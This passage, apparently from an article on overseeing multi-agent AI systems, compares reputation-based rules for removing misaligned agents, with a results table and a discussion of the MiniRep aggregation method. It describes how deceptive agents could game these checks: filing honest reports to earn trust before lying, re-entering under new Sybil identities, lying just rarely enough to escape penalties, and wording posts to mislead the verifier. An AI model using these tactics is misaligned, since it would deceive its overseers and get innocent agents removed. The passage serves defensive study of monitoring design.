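To compare the rules, Ye and Steinhardt tracked what share of the violators and what share of the innocent agents each rule had removed as a simulation went on. They summarised the two shares in a single number, which is 1 if a rule does no better than removing agents at random and higher if it singles out violators. The first three columns show results with the misaligned agents that had received extra training. The last column shows each rule's worst result across all 12 combinations of environment and type of misaligned agent:

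| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery | Worst of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Ye and Steinhardt report that their best rule removed half as many innocent agents as the naive rule when both removed the same share of violators.

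EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, and it usually needed less checking than Checked because unreliable agents triggered fewer checks. RepVote did better in the fishery with the specially trained agents, perhaps because even the misaligned agents' reports were mostly accurate there and heavily penalizing the occasional false one discarded useful information.

Backfire is the riskiest choice. It did best against chatbot agents explicitly instructed to abuse reports, scoring 6.83, because each lie could get the liar removed. But with the specially trained agents in the same environment, it did worse than random removal. It treats a single mistake like systematic lying, and the verifier's mistakes also remove honest reporters. If the verifier wrongly rejects one honest report in twenty, an honest agent has slightly less than an even chance of surviving 14 reports.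 Reporting doesn't benefit the reporter, so agents that understand this risk would probably stay silent.

EscRepVote avoids that problem because it never removes an agent for a false report and only reduces the agent's influence over later checks. An agent that otherwise follows the rules can therefore lie about others and remain in the system. A liar could also recover its influence by returning under a new name with a score of 2/3, so the reliability of the scores depends on how well the ledger protects against Sybil identities.

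### Trust earned and then misused

In the calculation for careful liars, they can file all their true reports first and save the false ones for later. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this tactic in a different setting, where ten language-model agents answer the same question and a system combines their answers. If the system gives more weight to agents with a good record, malicious agents can answer honestly until they have enough influence and then submit wrong answers.

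One of the paper's examples asks for the centre of a circle. Seven honest agents give the correct answer, (3, −1), while three malicious agents with excellent records all answer (3, 1). The wrong answer wins if each malicious agent has more than 2⅓ times the weight of an honest one.

MiniRep, the system proposed in the paper, assesses each new answer before counting it, whatever the agent's past record. It checks how well the answer agrees with the others, uses a small language model to judge whether it looks correct, and searches for signs of manipulation. It also limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model.

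The benefit against agents that first build up trust was small. In eight tests on programming tasks, MiniRep beat the best of seven competing methods five times, tied twice and lost once. It won by only one to three tasks out of 100. Its lead was larger in mathematics, where it averaged 62.0 per cent under all types of attack, compared with 54.4 per cent for the best competitor. But it had nearly the same lead when nobody attacked, so most of this advantage came from choosing better answers in general.

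A ledger can't fully copy this method, because it often has only one witness and so no other answers to compare. The colluding liars in Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiment were easier to catch because their partners had first-hand experience of them. But a ledger can still keep a reporter's record separate from the evidence about the target. Under EscRepVote, a report from an agent with a perfect record leads only to a check, which a newcomer's first report can also trigger. A trusted agent can therefore waste the verifier's time, but it can't get an innocent agent removed unless the verifier makes a mistake. The danger would be much greater if an operator skipped the check for reporters with high scores to save money.

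### Honest mistakes and the verifier

Escalating penalties eventually discredit honest reporters too, because they also make mistakes. To stay at 2/3 or above, the level at which its report alone triggers a check, an agent needs a total of 6 confirmed reports after its first mistake, 18 after its second and 36 after its third. An agent that gets one report in ten wrong has only 27 by its third mistake, so it falls below that level. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, probably too few for this problem to appear.

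Letting old reports expire would help. If only the last 20 counted, the honest agent would typically have 18 confirmed reports and 2 rejected ones, which gives exactly 2/3. The agent that lies two times out of three would stay near 0.03. But a patient agent could lie in one of every ten reports indefinitely. An operator that can't distinguish lies from mistakes has to tolerate this if it wants to keep honest reporters who err just as often.

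All the scores also depend on the verifier, because v and f count its decisions, which may be wrong. If it confirms a lie, an innocent agent is removed and the liar's score goes up. Consistent errors are worse than random ones. If the verifier never recognises a certain kind of harm, such as a small overcharge hidden in many transactions, a newcomer that correctly reports three cases of it would see its score drop from 2/3 to about 0.10 under EscRepVote. Its later reports would then carry little weight, even though it was the only agent that had noticed the problem.

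Ye and Steinhardt used a very small model as the verifier so that checks would take little compute, and they gave it only the agents' actions, which is probably all a real operator would see. They acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could attack the verifier directly, for example by wording its posts to mislead it, and their experiments did not cover such attacks. One possible improvement they mention is a light first check followed by a more intensive one. For a protection norm, the second check would be most useful on rejected reports of harm to humans, before those reports count against whoever filed them.
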